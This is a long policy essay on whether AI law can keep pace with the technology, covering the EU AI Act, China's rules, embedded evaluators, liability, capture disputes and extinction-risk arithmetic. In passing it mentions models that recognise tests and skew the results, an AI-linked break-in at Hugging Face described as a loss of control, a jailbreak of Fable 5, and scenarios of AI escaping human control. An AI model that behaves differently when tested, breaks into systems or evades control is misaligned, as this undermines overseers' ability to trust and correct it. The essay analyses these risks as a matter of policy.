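Half of the wait came after legislators had agreed on the text. They chose that delay, mostly to give companies and regulators time to prepare, and could have chosen a shorter one.

The EU rewrote part of its AI Act during negotiations to cover general-purpose models. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their use, such as screening job applicants, and put the heaviest duties on whoever sold systems for risky uses. A general-purpose model has no single use, so it did not fit these categories. National governments had already started to add such systems to their draft when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but the position they adopted six days later left the details to a later Commission decision. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted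 a version that put duties directly on developers of "foundation models". That November France, Germany and Italy pushed for codes of conduct instead, and the dispute nearly prevented a deal. The final Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models.

Accelerationists can fairly say that the Commission's draft of the AI Act failed to anticipate the most important development in the field, which came about nineteen months later. But the EU could fix the mistake because it hadn't yet passed the Act. If the Act had passed in mid-2022, legislators would have had to start again with an amendment.

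### Governments that moved faster

China published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, and the final rules took effect on 15 August, about four months later. The Cyberspace Administration of China could move that fast because it did not need a legislature's vote, and it gave the public one month to comment.

The draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which nobody who trains a model on the internet can do. After complaints, the regulator asked only for effective steps to improve the data, and it exempted models that companies don't offer to the public. Companies still had to register their chatbots and keep the output in line with "core socialist values". Baidu unveiled its Ernie Bot in March but didn't open it to the general public until the end of August. The rules gave wide discretion to the agency that wrote and enforced them,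 and challenging it in court would be risky for a Chinese company.

Acting quickly did not keep China's rules up to date either. China had adopted an earlier set, on deepfakes and other synthetic media, only days before ChatGPT came out, and within five months it was drafting new ones. It sensibly called the 2023 measures "interim".

Democracies can be quick as well. California's SB 53 took effect within a year of its introduction, though its duties are light and it followed a stricter bill that the governor had vetoed. President Biden issued his executive order without a vote, but his successor could undo it the same way, and Trump repealed it less than fifteen months later.

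### What follows from the lag

People who agree that AI moves faster than law draw three different conclusions from it. Thierer and his allies conclude that governments should mostly hold back. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) complains that "the instinct to legislate outruns its justification". In Lawfare, critics of early rules argue that any AI law should be temporary and that doing nothing may be best.

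In his June essay, Amodei started from the same premise but concluded that the law must speed up. He compared Congress to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He had supported transparency laws while the risks were vague, but thought Mythos Preview had made those risks clear. He wanted an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory outside tests and the power to block a release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that his ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

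The remaining option is to slow the technology down. Marchant listed this years ago as one of two basic responses, along with improving the legal system. Amodei adopted it in September, three months after his essay on faster law. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and have a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

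One argument for waiting, in Rinehart's *The Value of Waiting* (2025), borrows from finance the idea that an option to act later has value when the future is uncertain. As an invented example, suppose there is a 40% chance that a new kind of model is dangerous, and a rule that costs society 10 would prevent harm of 30 if it is. Passing the rule now is worth 0.4 × 30 − 10 = 2. Waiting to find out, and passing the rule only if the model is dangerous, is worth 0.4 × (30 − 10) = 8. But if harm of h happens before the late rule takes effect, waiting is worth 8 − 0.4h, which is more than 2 only if h is below 15, or half of the total harm.

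A slow legislature often can't put off regulating AI the way a fast one can, because the option to act later is worth less to it. This weakens the argument that lawmakers should hold off because law is slow. Those who make that argument can correctly reply that a slow legislature will also be slow to repeal a bad rule. The question is then whether rules or technologies are harder to undo.

The effect of slow government also depends on who has to wait. Amodei complains in the same essay that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through regulation in the United States or Europe, and he fears that AI will flood the system with new ones. Slow regulators delay drugs because nobody may sell a drug without approval. A frontier developer can mostly release a model unless a law forbids it, so while legislators deliberate, the public goes without protection. If developers needed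 a licence, they would have to wait, and accelerationists would have much more reason to complain about delay.

### Leaving the details for later

Legislators can keep a law from becoming outdated by putting only the goal in the statute. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be, for example, accurate and robust. The Commission then asks Europe's standards bodies to work out which tests and methods achieve this, and regulators presume that a company following the standard complies with the law. Engineers can revise a standard without another vote in parliament.

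The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the EU has since postponed the duties that depended on their work. For general-purpose models, the Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice. It was due in May 2025 and came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties for those models began. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. So delegation moved some of the delay from the legislature to the committees, where companies also have more of the expertise.

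In *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, Thierer argues that agencies are overwhelmed too, and that informal, experimental "soft law", which he prefers, is already filling the gap. Soft law is quicker to write, but researchers who reviewed soft law programmes for AI found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for enforcing their commitments. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* reports this finding but still supports the approach.

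Legislators could also tie duties to what a model can do. They would name a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a virus, and require developers to test for it at set points in training. Stronger safeguards would become compulsory once a model had that capability. Such a rule is attractive because lawmakers don't have to predict when that will happen. Anthropic suggests that governments start with a light version and tighten it as capabilities and testing improve.

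In the United States these triggers exist mainly in companies' own policies. They depend on reliable tests, and a model that recognises a test can make its results unreliable. Tests also become outdated. METR had trouble measuring above 16 hours because models improved faster than it could build longer tasks. Somebody would have to keep paying for new tests, and a legislature that wrote a particular test into law would again risk the law falling behind the technology.

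### Private regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, now one of Anthropic's leaders, proposed a market for regulation in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set a target, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license private regulators to achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would check their results and take away the licences of those that failed, so officials would no longer need to understand each new model.

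A developer might hire the most lenient regulator. Banks paid the credit rating agencies that gave top grades to bad mortgage securities before the crash of 2008. Hadfield and Clark rely on government checks to prevent this, but those checks work best when accidents are frequent. If a private regulator's clients together had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would be a 95% chance of five years without one, and the government couldn't tell whether the regulator was good or lucky.

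The idea has hardly been tried. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have set up something similar and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits, but it did not pass that year. In his June essay, Amodei offers licensed private evaluators as an alternative to a government agency.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators, outsiders with an employee's access, are meant to shorten the delay before problems become known. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why a test just before release comes too late. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so nobody could have caught it by testing the finished model. An embedded evaluator might have seen it at the time.

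Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. It aims to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly, but it can't veto METR's findings. SecureBio, a newer evaluator that reviews biological and chemical risks, gets less information and needs approval to publish.

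Those terms took some negotiation. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September that evaluators would have editorial independence. But sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said the companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

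OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four assessors on 16 November. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. METR is studying the company's largest reinforcement learning run, with a narrower scope than it had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the team members and can choose which staff they talk to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships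 with the assessors.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes another of Apollo's conditions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has refused. Mowshowitz seems right to be glad that the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but also right to say that it doesn't meet Altman's promise of employee-like access.

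The deeper weakness is that evaluators depend on developers to invite them back. METR and Redwood Research stood by their report on the Hugging Face incident and praised the access they eventually got. They also admitted that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, which affected how they drafted and redacted the report. A law that guaranteed access would remove much of that pressure. Even without one, METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic produced better public evidence about the speed of AI research than any government has. But somebody else still has to act on the dangers that evaluators report.

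### Suing after the harm

Courts can apply liability law to a new technology without waiting for a statute. An injured person sues, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care, and the prospect of damages makes other companies more careful. What counts as "reasonable care" can change as safety practice improves, so the standard goes out of date more slowly than a list of rules. Liability suits people who distrust advance regulation, and Sacks has cited it as a reason for companies to slow down on their own.

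Lawsuits also take time. A mother sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, in October 2024 over her teenage son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no final ruling on how much care a chatbot company owes its users. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI.

Liability also works poorly for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $10 billion, so it has a financial reason to spend only a tenth of what the risk would justify on prevention. Compulsory insurance would help with moderate accidents, but no insurer could cover a $10 trillion loss.

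Amodei, as quoted on thezvi, wants liability alongside regulation and thinks a company that complies with an AI law should still be open to lawsuits. Both may soon be at issue in California, which sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The case could take years, and OpenAI will probably have replaced the models involved long before it ends.

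## Which is harder to undo, an early rule or an unregulated technology?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma that both sides of the AI debate rely on. While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't know what it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the 1900s thought the car's worst problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. The commissioners couldn't have foreseen smog and traffic jams, and by the time those arrived, cities relied on cars.

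Accelerationists use the first half of the Collingridge dilemma, arguing that nobody knows yet what advanced AI will do, so any rule written now will probably be wrong. They add that a wrong rule will last. Their critics use the second half, warning that if governments wait until the harms are obvious, AI will be too deeply embedded to change. Both halves are true, so the dilemma doesn't favour either side by itself. Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes people can notice early and correct easily, a standard that can be applied to both AI rules and AI releases.

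### How a bad rule lasts

American federal regulations filled about 23,000 pages in 1960 and more than 180,000 by 2020. Page counts are a crude measure, since some pages grant exemptions, but the growth fits the accelerationists' complaint that governments add rules much more often than they remove them.

One reason a rule is hard to undo is that some people come to depend on it. New York capped its number of taxis in 1937. By 2014 a permit to run one sold for about $1 million, and a mayor who issued thousands more would have ruined drivers who had borrowed to buy theirs. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, and American aviation fitted his theory well. Between 1950 and 1974 the Civil Aeronautics Board approved none of the 79 applications it received from companies that wanted to start scheduled airlines.

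Bad rules are also hard to notice. The victims of a dangerous drug that a regulator approved can be identified and can sue, but people who die because it delayed a good drug don't know that the drug would have saved them. Similarly, if a rule deters someone from founding a start-up, there is no company to complain to Congress. This is a serious point against early rules by Collingridge's standard, because people can't correct a mistake they never see.

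Sacks expects AI rules to follow this pattern. In August 2026 he attacked a plan for a body like FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. He attributed the plan to Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him as calling the "self" in self-regulation a fig leaf, because the body would answer to the government and approve models before release. He called this a "DMV for AI", where models would wait in a queue, and predicted "pure regulatory capture".

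A queue alone doesn't produce regulatory capture, which requires a rule that hurts challengers more than it hurts leaders. The leading companies release the most models, so they might wait in the queue more than anyone else. In the autumn, Sacks claimed to have found a rule that does hurt challengers more.

### The 10^25 dispute

On 30 November, after Amodei had asked Congress for a law, Sacks objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said it was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models, so smaller companies and independent developers would face costs that richer laboratories could absorb more easily. He had made a similar complaint in October, when Anthropic was showing a draft bill to members of Congress. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's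 AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he allowed that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but thought the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

Sacks is right that *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A well-funded start-up could afford a training run of that size. About 625 H100s running at half their rated speed would finish it in a year, which would cost about $11 million if each chip rented for $2 an hour. A law that used this threshold alone would cover many companies far from the frontier, and more of them every year as chips got cheaper.

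But Anthropic would apply that threshold only to companies with $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Under the framework, a start-up below both limits would have no obligations, however much compute it used. The draft bill also has a $500 million revenue test (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). EconoTimes mentions neither size test in its account of the charge.

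Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered Sacks directly on this point. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, responded in October to what he saw as the four main criticisms of the draft, and the compute threshold wasn't among them. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces his reply.

Sacks's argument looks wrong about small start-ups, but because it includes the word "eventually", it looks partly right about successful medium-sized companies. A software company can earn $500 million from AI without being near the frontier, and if it then trained its own model above 10^25 FLOP, it would have the same duties as Anthropic. Companies can also reach that size quickly. Anthropic's revenue rose from $400 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith*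 (2026).

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggested a revenue limit of around $100 million. The company has since raised that figure fivefold, which is also hard to reconcile with the claim that it wants to burden smaller rivals.

### The same bill for a start-up and a giant

The table shows hypothetical yearly compliance costs as a share of a developer's revenue under three versions of the law. Under the first, every covered developer pays $10 million. The second is the same but exempts developers with revenue below $500 million. In the third, duties grow with the company, so compliance costs $1 million for developers with revenue below $500 million, $10 million from there to $5 billion, and $50 million above that.

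| Developer | Annual revenue | No exemption | Exemption | Growing duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $20 million | 50% | 0% | 5% |
| Company just over the limit | $510 million | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Anthropic in 2025 | $4.6 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Leading laboratory | $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

With no exemption, the start-up pays 2,500 times as large a share of its revenue as the leading laboratory, and it would probably close or stay below the compute threshold. The arithmetic supports the accelerationists' case. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found a similar effect after the GDPR took effect: websites dropped some of the outside companies that handled their data, mostly smaller ones, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of that effect had faded by the end of the year.

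An exemption solves the problem for start-ups but shifts it to companies with just over $500 million in revenue. Such a company still pays about 100 times as large a share of its revenue as the leading laboratory does. Its costs also jump when it crosses the limit. If it keeps 20% of its revenue as profit, it needs another $50 million in sales to make up for the jump, so it has a reason to stay small, as French companies do at 49 employees.

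Duties that grow with the company make the jump less abrupt. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July 2026, takes this approach. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, under the bill anyone who trains a model above 10^26 FLOP must publish transparency reports and report incidents. A developer that has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent $1 billion on AI development over three years must register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit. The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The roughly five companies in this tier must also keep a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously.

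Exemptions based on revenue alone can miss well-funded developers that sell little. An earlier House draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. A laboratory with billions from investors and nothing to sell could have trained a frontier model without being covered. Anthropic's spending test covers such a laboratory, and so does the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act. Complying would not burden the laboratory much. If it earned $20 million and spent $1.5 billion, a $10 million compliance bill would equal half of its revenue but less than 1% of its spending.

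### Capture by a weak law

Safety advocates criticized Anthropic's draft bill for almost the opposite fault. Under the draft, the government could stop a model only to prevent an imminent catastrophe, meaning one that would kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and that no other agency could suspend a model. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the pay didn't depend on the findings.

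Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's leaked draft bill is weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could prevent stronger regulation later. Mowshowitz (thezvi) suspects in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than it fears a government too weak to enforce rules against everyone. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic then said it would revise the draft.

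This version of the capture charge fits the draft better than Sacks's. The size tests exempt small rivals, so Anthropic would gain little from the burdens the draft imposes. It could gain a lot from a mild national law that replaced stricter state ones and let a judge check the Commerce Department's actions against it. People who worry about capture should therefore watch for laws that are too light as well as too heavy.

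A company can also be sincere and still write rules that suit it. Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* defends Anthropic's good faith by pointing to its long record of worrying about safety, but grants that regulation often helps incumbents. Karpf largely agrees that Amodei is sincere but isn't reassured by it. In his September article, he says that everything Amodei proposed would benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic would revise any proposal that got in its way.

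Sacks and Karpf even criticize the same organization, METR. Sacks wrote that it was "intertwined with Anthropic’s investors and staff", in the post that Townhall reproduced. Karpf cites another writer's argument that METR is neither independent enough nor large enough to check the company. He expects evaluators embedded at the company to work beside employees who earn several times as much, and then to apply for jobs there. He draws a comparison with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

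They draw opposite conclusions from this. Sacks wants no regulatory approval process, while Karpf wants evaluators to have the force of government behind them. Karpf points out that bank supervisors have access to banks because the law requires banks to admit them. He also mentions former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan's argument that the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

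Karpf's remedy works better against the capture of evaluators, because a company that can't refuse an inspector has less influence over what the inspector writes. It works less well against capture of the agency itself, as happened at the Civil Aeronautics Board. Anthropic's framework has some ideas that would help with both, including random assignment of evaluators, pooled funding, and a waiting period before evaluators can work for a developer. Anthropic told critics in October that it was still thinking about how to stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator.

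### Have AI rules only tightened?

Some accelerationists claim that regulation only ever gets stricter. The short history of AI law contradicts them.

The EU's AI Act was due to apply most of its duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside products such as lifts and medical devices a year later. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, postponed the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment also tightened the law by adding a ban on sexual images made without consent.

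In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down and made the developers liable for certain catastrophes. Legislators weakened its successor, SB 53. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists the concessions to opponents, including dropping independent audits and raising the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million.

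Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026.

These cases refute the claim that AI rules only tighten. But in each case, politicians backed down before companies had to comply, when nobody had yet invested in the rule. Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order is the one clear removal of an AI rule already in force, and executive orders are the easiest kind of rule to remove. The accelerationists' narrower claim, that laws are hard to repeal once an industry has adapted to them, is untested for AI because no major AI law is old enough.

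Other industries suggest that repeal is possible but slow. Congress opened the American airline market to competition in 1978 and later abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, although most large airlines had opposed deregulation. Fares fell, but by 1978 the board had been keeping newcomers out for forty years.

### What nobody can take back

A government can repeal a bad law, even if it does so late, but some mistakes with AI can't be corrected. For example, if a developer publishes a model's weights and the model turns out to be dangerous, nobody can get all the copies back.

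Accelerationists can reply that something irreversible can still be harmless. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model, because it feared misuse. It published the full model that November with no obvious ill effects, and GPT-2 is now mainly of historical interest. A published model also becomes less dangerous as defenders improve their tools. This is a good argument about hacking, where people can fix the flaws an old model can find, but it's less convincing for biology, because the human immune system can't be updated like software.

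Dependence on a technology can in principle be undone, but it may take generations. American doctors warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s. The United States didn't ban it for road vehicles until 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021. Engineers had alternatives all along, but refineries and car engines relied on lead.

Investors and suppliers already depend on frontier AI. Anthropic expects to spend $518 billion on infrastructure over the next decade, and Big Technology reports that about 80% of that can't be cancelled. Anthropic has promised $111 billion to Alphabet and $110 billion to Amazon. AI investment accounts for half of the growth in earnings per share among S&P 500 companies. A law that sharply cut AI spending in 2027 could hurt almost anyone with a pension, whereas in 2022 it would have been a problem for a few laboratories.

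Companies with that much at stake can also spend heavily on politics. Meta put $65 million into the 2026 elections to oppose AI regulation, though it then withdrew $25 million, which is unusual. The spending seems to have had little effect, since the Democrats won anyway, so rich companies don't always get the laws they want.

The worst case is that people permanently lose control of an advanced AI system. Accelerationists point to other irreversible losses. They argue that people could die waiting for a delayed cure, and some also fear that a state with control over all AI could never be removed from power. The table compares more ordinary decisions.

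| Decision | What it takes to undo | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing an executive order | A president's signature | Usually little |
| Passing a federal law | The House, usually 60 senators, and the president | Companies that closed or never started |
| Offering a model on the developer's own servers | The developer switches it off | Whatever users have already done with it |
| Publishing a model's weights | Nobody can do it | The copies |

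Most rules are therefore easier to undo than an open-weight release, but harder to undo than a release on the developer's own servers. This supports the critics when a developer plans to release the weights of a model that might be very dangerous. If a law would instead require approval before any chatbot is released, it supports the accelerationists, since a company can withdraw a bad chatbot in an afternoon. That second conclusion is weaker when many people depend on a model, because the company may then have very strong reasons not to switch it off.

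### The power to switch off a model

Licensing would also concentrate power. An agency that can refuse a licence can favour its friends, and only a few rich companies may be able to get one.

The events of June 2026 make this fear easy to understand. When the Trump administration used export controls against two Anthropic models, it cited a jailbreak of one of them, Fable 5. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #173*, the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to fix some code, and models already on sale could find the same flaws. The administration wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak before Fable 5 returned. Mowshowitz thought that was impossible, because a model that can fix insecure code must be able to recognise it. The administration had already barred Anthropic from the Pentagon in February.

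Officials imposed the restrictions on 12 June and lifted them 18 days later, on 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Even so, Mowshowitz thinks the intervention permanently damaged relations with American allies and the reputation of American technology.

In an argument accelerationists would like, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, says that even someone who takes safety seriously might want to weaken the government's emergency shutdown power if they didn't trust the president to use it responsibly.

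Yet the administration did all this without an AI licensing law. When accelerationists keep Congress from legislating, officials can still stop a model, but their power to do so has no clear limits. Under Anthropic's proposed framework, the agency could act only on listed violations, would have to go to court, and would have to treat equally capable models alike. Mowshowitz also wants a formal procedure, but he would have the government stop the model first and let the company challenge the order afterwards. Which is better depends on whether officials are more likely to respond too slowly to a dangerous model or abusively to a safe one, and the events of June were an example of only the second.

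### Locking in the absence of rules

A government can also make deregulation permanent. In the United States, it can do this through pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without putting federal safety rules in their place. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Trump tried to achieve something similar without Congress through an executive order in December 2025, and in March 2026 the White House again asked Congress to override state laws that imposed "undue burdens".

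In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that it would have placed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies develop AI, in exchange for mandatory federal audits of the largest developers. States could still have regulated how people use AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* adds that the draft could have overridden three state laws on frontier developers, but not rules on companion chatbots.

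Anthropic's October draft would have overridden state rules on disclosing risks, outside audits and reporting incidents. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that Democrats have mostly resisted such proposals, while technology groups complain that differing state laws cost too much to follow. Critics were especially worried about the draft's timing, because the outgoing Republican Congress could have passed the override before the new Congress met. Anthropic promised to narrow the language. On 30 November Amodei wrote, as quoted on thezvi, that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

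The technology groups have a point, because paying lawyers to deal with fifty states' laws is another fixed cost, and it would be hardest on small companies. Given their argument about start-ups, accelerationists therefore have a decent reason to want one national law.

The difficulty of undoing early rules gives accelerationists less reason to want a federal AI law that no state may exceed. If California passes a bad law, its legislature can amend it, and companies can see how other states manage without it. If Congress passes a weak law that overrides the states, nobody can strengthen it without the House, the Senate and the president. Such a law can last for decades. Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, also overrides conflicting state laws. Congress passed it when few Americans were online, and it's still in force, although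 both Trump and Biden have called for its repeal.

### Expiry dates and reviews

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. It seems to suit AI well, because a mistaken rule would disappear without anyone having to organise a repeal.

Legislators often renew expiring laws without much thought. In 1998 Congress banned states from taxing internet access for three years, the same length as the freeze in the Great American AI Act. It repeatedly extended the ban, then made it permanent in 2016. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave 16 surveillance powers an expiry date and made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Sunset clauses do sometimes work as designed. Congress let its ban on certain assault weapons expire in 2004, after ten years.

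That last example also shows that an expiry date can hurt the critics, because opponents of a law only need to block its renewal. A safety law passed in 2027 and set to expire in 2030 could lapse, perhaps just as models became much more dangerous. A fairer arrangement would put the same expiry date on the federal duties and on the pre-emption of state laws. If Congress then failed to agree on a renewal, the states would get their powers back.

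Regular reviews carry less risk, because the law stays in force while officials adjust it. Anthropic wants an agency to review at least once a year which developers the rules cover, and it suggests eventually adding a threshold based on what models can do. But reviews work only if someone has the authority to act on them. SB 53 originally let California's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, but legislators removed that power to satisfy the bill's opponents. Only a new law can now tighten or loosen the definition, which the opponents may regret if cheaper chips eventually bring small companies above 10^26 FLOP.

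An expiry date won't work on model weights once they have been published. A developer that delays publishing them, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, can at least change its mind before releasing them.

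## Does uncertainty about catastrophe favour speed or caution?

If a government delays advanced AI, people whom AI might have saved will die in the meantime, and the government can't undo those deaths. About 60 million people die each year, mostly of disease and old age, and Andreessen blames anyone who slows AI down for the deaths it could have prevented. His critics worry that advanced AI could kill everyone. Nobody knows how likely that is or how many lives AI would save, so the dispute is largely about how to decide without knowing either.

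Matthew Barnett, one of the founders of Mechanize, makes a more careful case for speed than Andreessen does. He points out that experts still disagree about what a housing rule will do in twenty or thirty years, although they have plenty of data. He therefore doesn't believe claims about how AI policy will affect the world over billions of years. He thinks governments should go by foreseeable effects, such as better medicine and higher incomes for those now alive. He would still accept a one-year delay if it cut the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay to cut it by one point.

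### What a year's delay costs

Suppose that advanced AI would end all 60 million deaths a year as soon as it arrived, which is a generous assumption. A year's delay would then mean 60 million deaths, or about 0.75% of the world's 8 billion people. A 0.75% chance of everyone dying would cause as many deaths on average. So if only people now alive count, the delay is worthwhile when it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

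| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death | 0.75 points |
| AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | 0.075 points |
| AI would prevent every death, and extinction would also cost 100 billion future lives | 0.056 points |
| The delay doesn't reduce the risk | No delay is justified |

Both of Barnett's verdicts are consistent with this calculation. A ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by about 7.5 percentage points, so one point isn't nearly enough. Lifland estimated that Amodei's waiting period would delay fully automated AI research by about two months. If AI's medical benefits also all came two months late, then by the same method the waiting period would need to cut the chance of extinction by 0.125 percentage points, or one in 800.

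The calculation treats every death as equally bad. But if AI cured diseases without slowing ageing, a typical person it saved might gain 10 years of life, while the average person would lose about 40 in an extinction. Counting years of life instead of deaths would then lower the break-even to about 0.19 points. The break-even is also lower if AI is very dangerous, because some of the people who die during a delay would otherwise have died in the catastrophe. With a 50% chance of extinction, and all deaths counted equally, it is about 0.38 points.

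AI wouldn't save lives as soon as it arrived. Barnett himself observes that more medical research in 1925 wouldn't have given hospitals MRI scanners, which also required other industries, such as large plants for liquefying helium. If clinical trials and factories hold up a cure, delaying AI by a year may delay the cure by less than a year.

Barnett uses the scanners to answer a different objection, that developers could speed up specialised medical tools while holding back general systems. He expects general AI agents, which could do many people's jobs, to improve health far more than a tool like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He also thinks the same abilities make such agents both useful and dangerous.

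Barnett's case depends mostly on the last row of the table. He thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that a delay would hardly reduce the risk. If he is right, even a short delay would cause more deaths than it prevented. Lifland thinks years of slowdown could make a large risk small, so he can accept the same arithmetic and reach the opposite conclusion.

### If future people count

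In his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste", the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. He estimated that the nearby galaxies could support more than 10^23 people if humanity spread through them, so every year of delay would lose a huge number of possible lives. But because the galaxies will last for billions of years, that loss is a tiny fraction of what would be lost through extinction. Bostrom calculated that cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

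Barnett replies that Bostrom's argument fits an asteroid better than AI. An asteroid could leave a lifeless planet, but AI systems that killed humanity would presumably survive and build a civilisation of their own. That would be a disaster for 8 billion people, but it wouldn't leave the universe empty. Some critics answer that machines may not be conscious, in which case nobody would enjoy that civilisation. Barnett thinks they have no good reason to suppose that only biological brains can matter morally.

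His reply works only if he is very confident that the machines' lives would have value. If there is a 10% chance that those lives would be worthless, the expected loss is 10^22 lives, which is far more than 60 million. His doubts about prediction don't help much either, because we can know that an extinct species will have no descendants without forecasting the next billion years.

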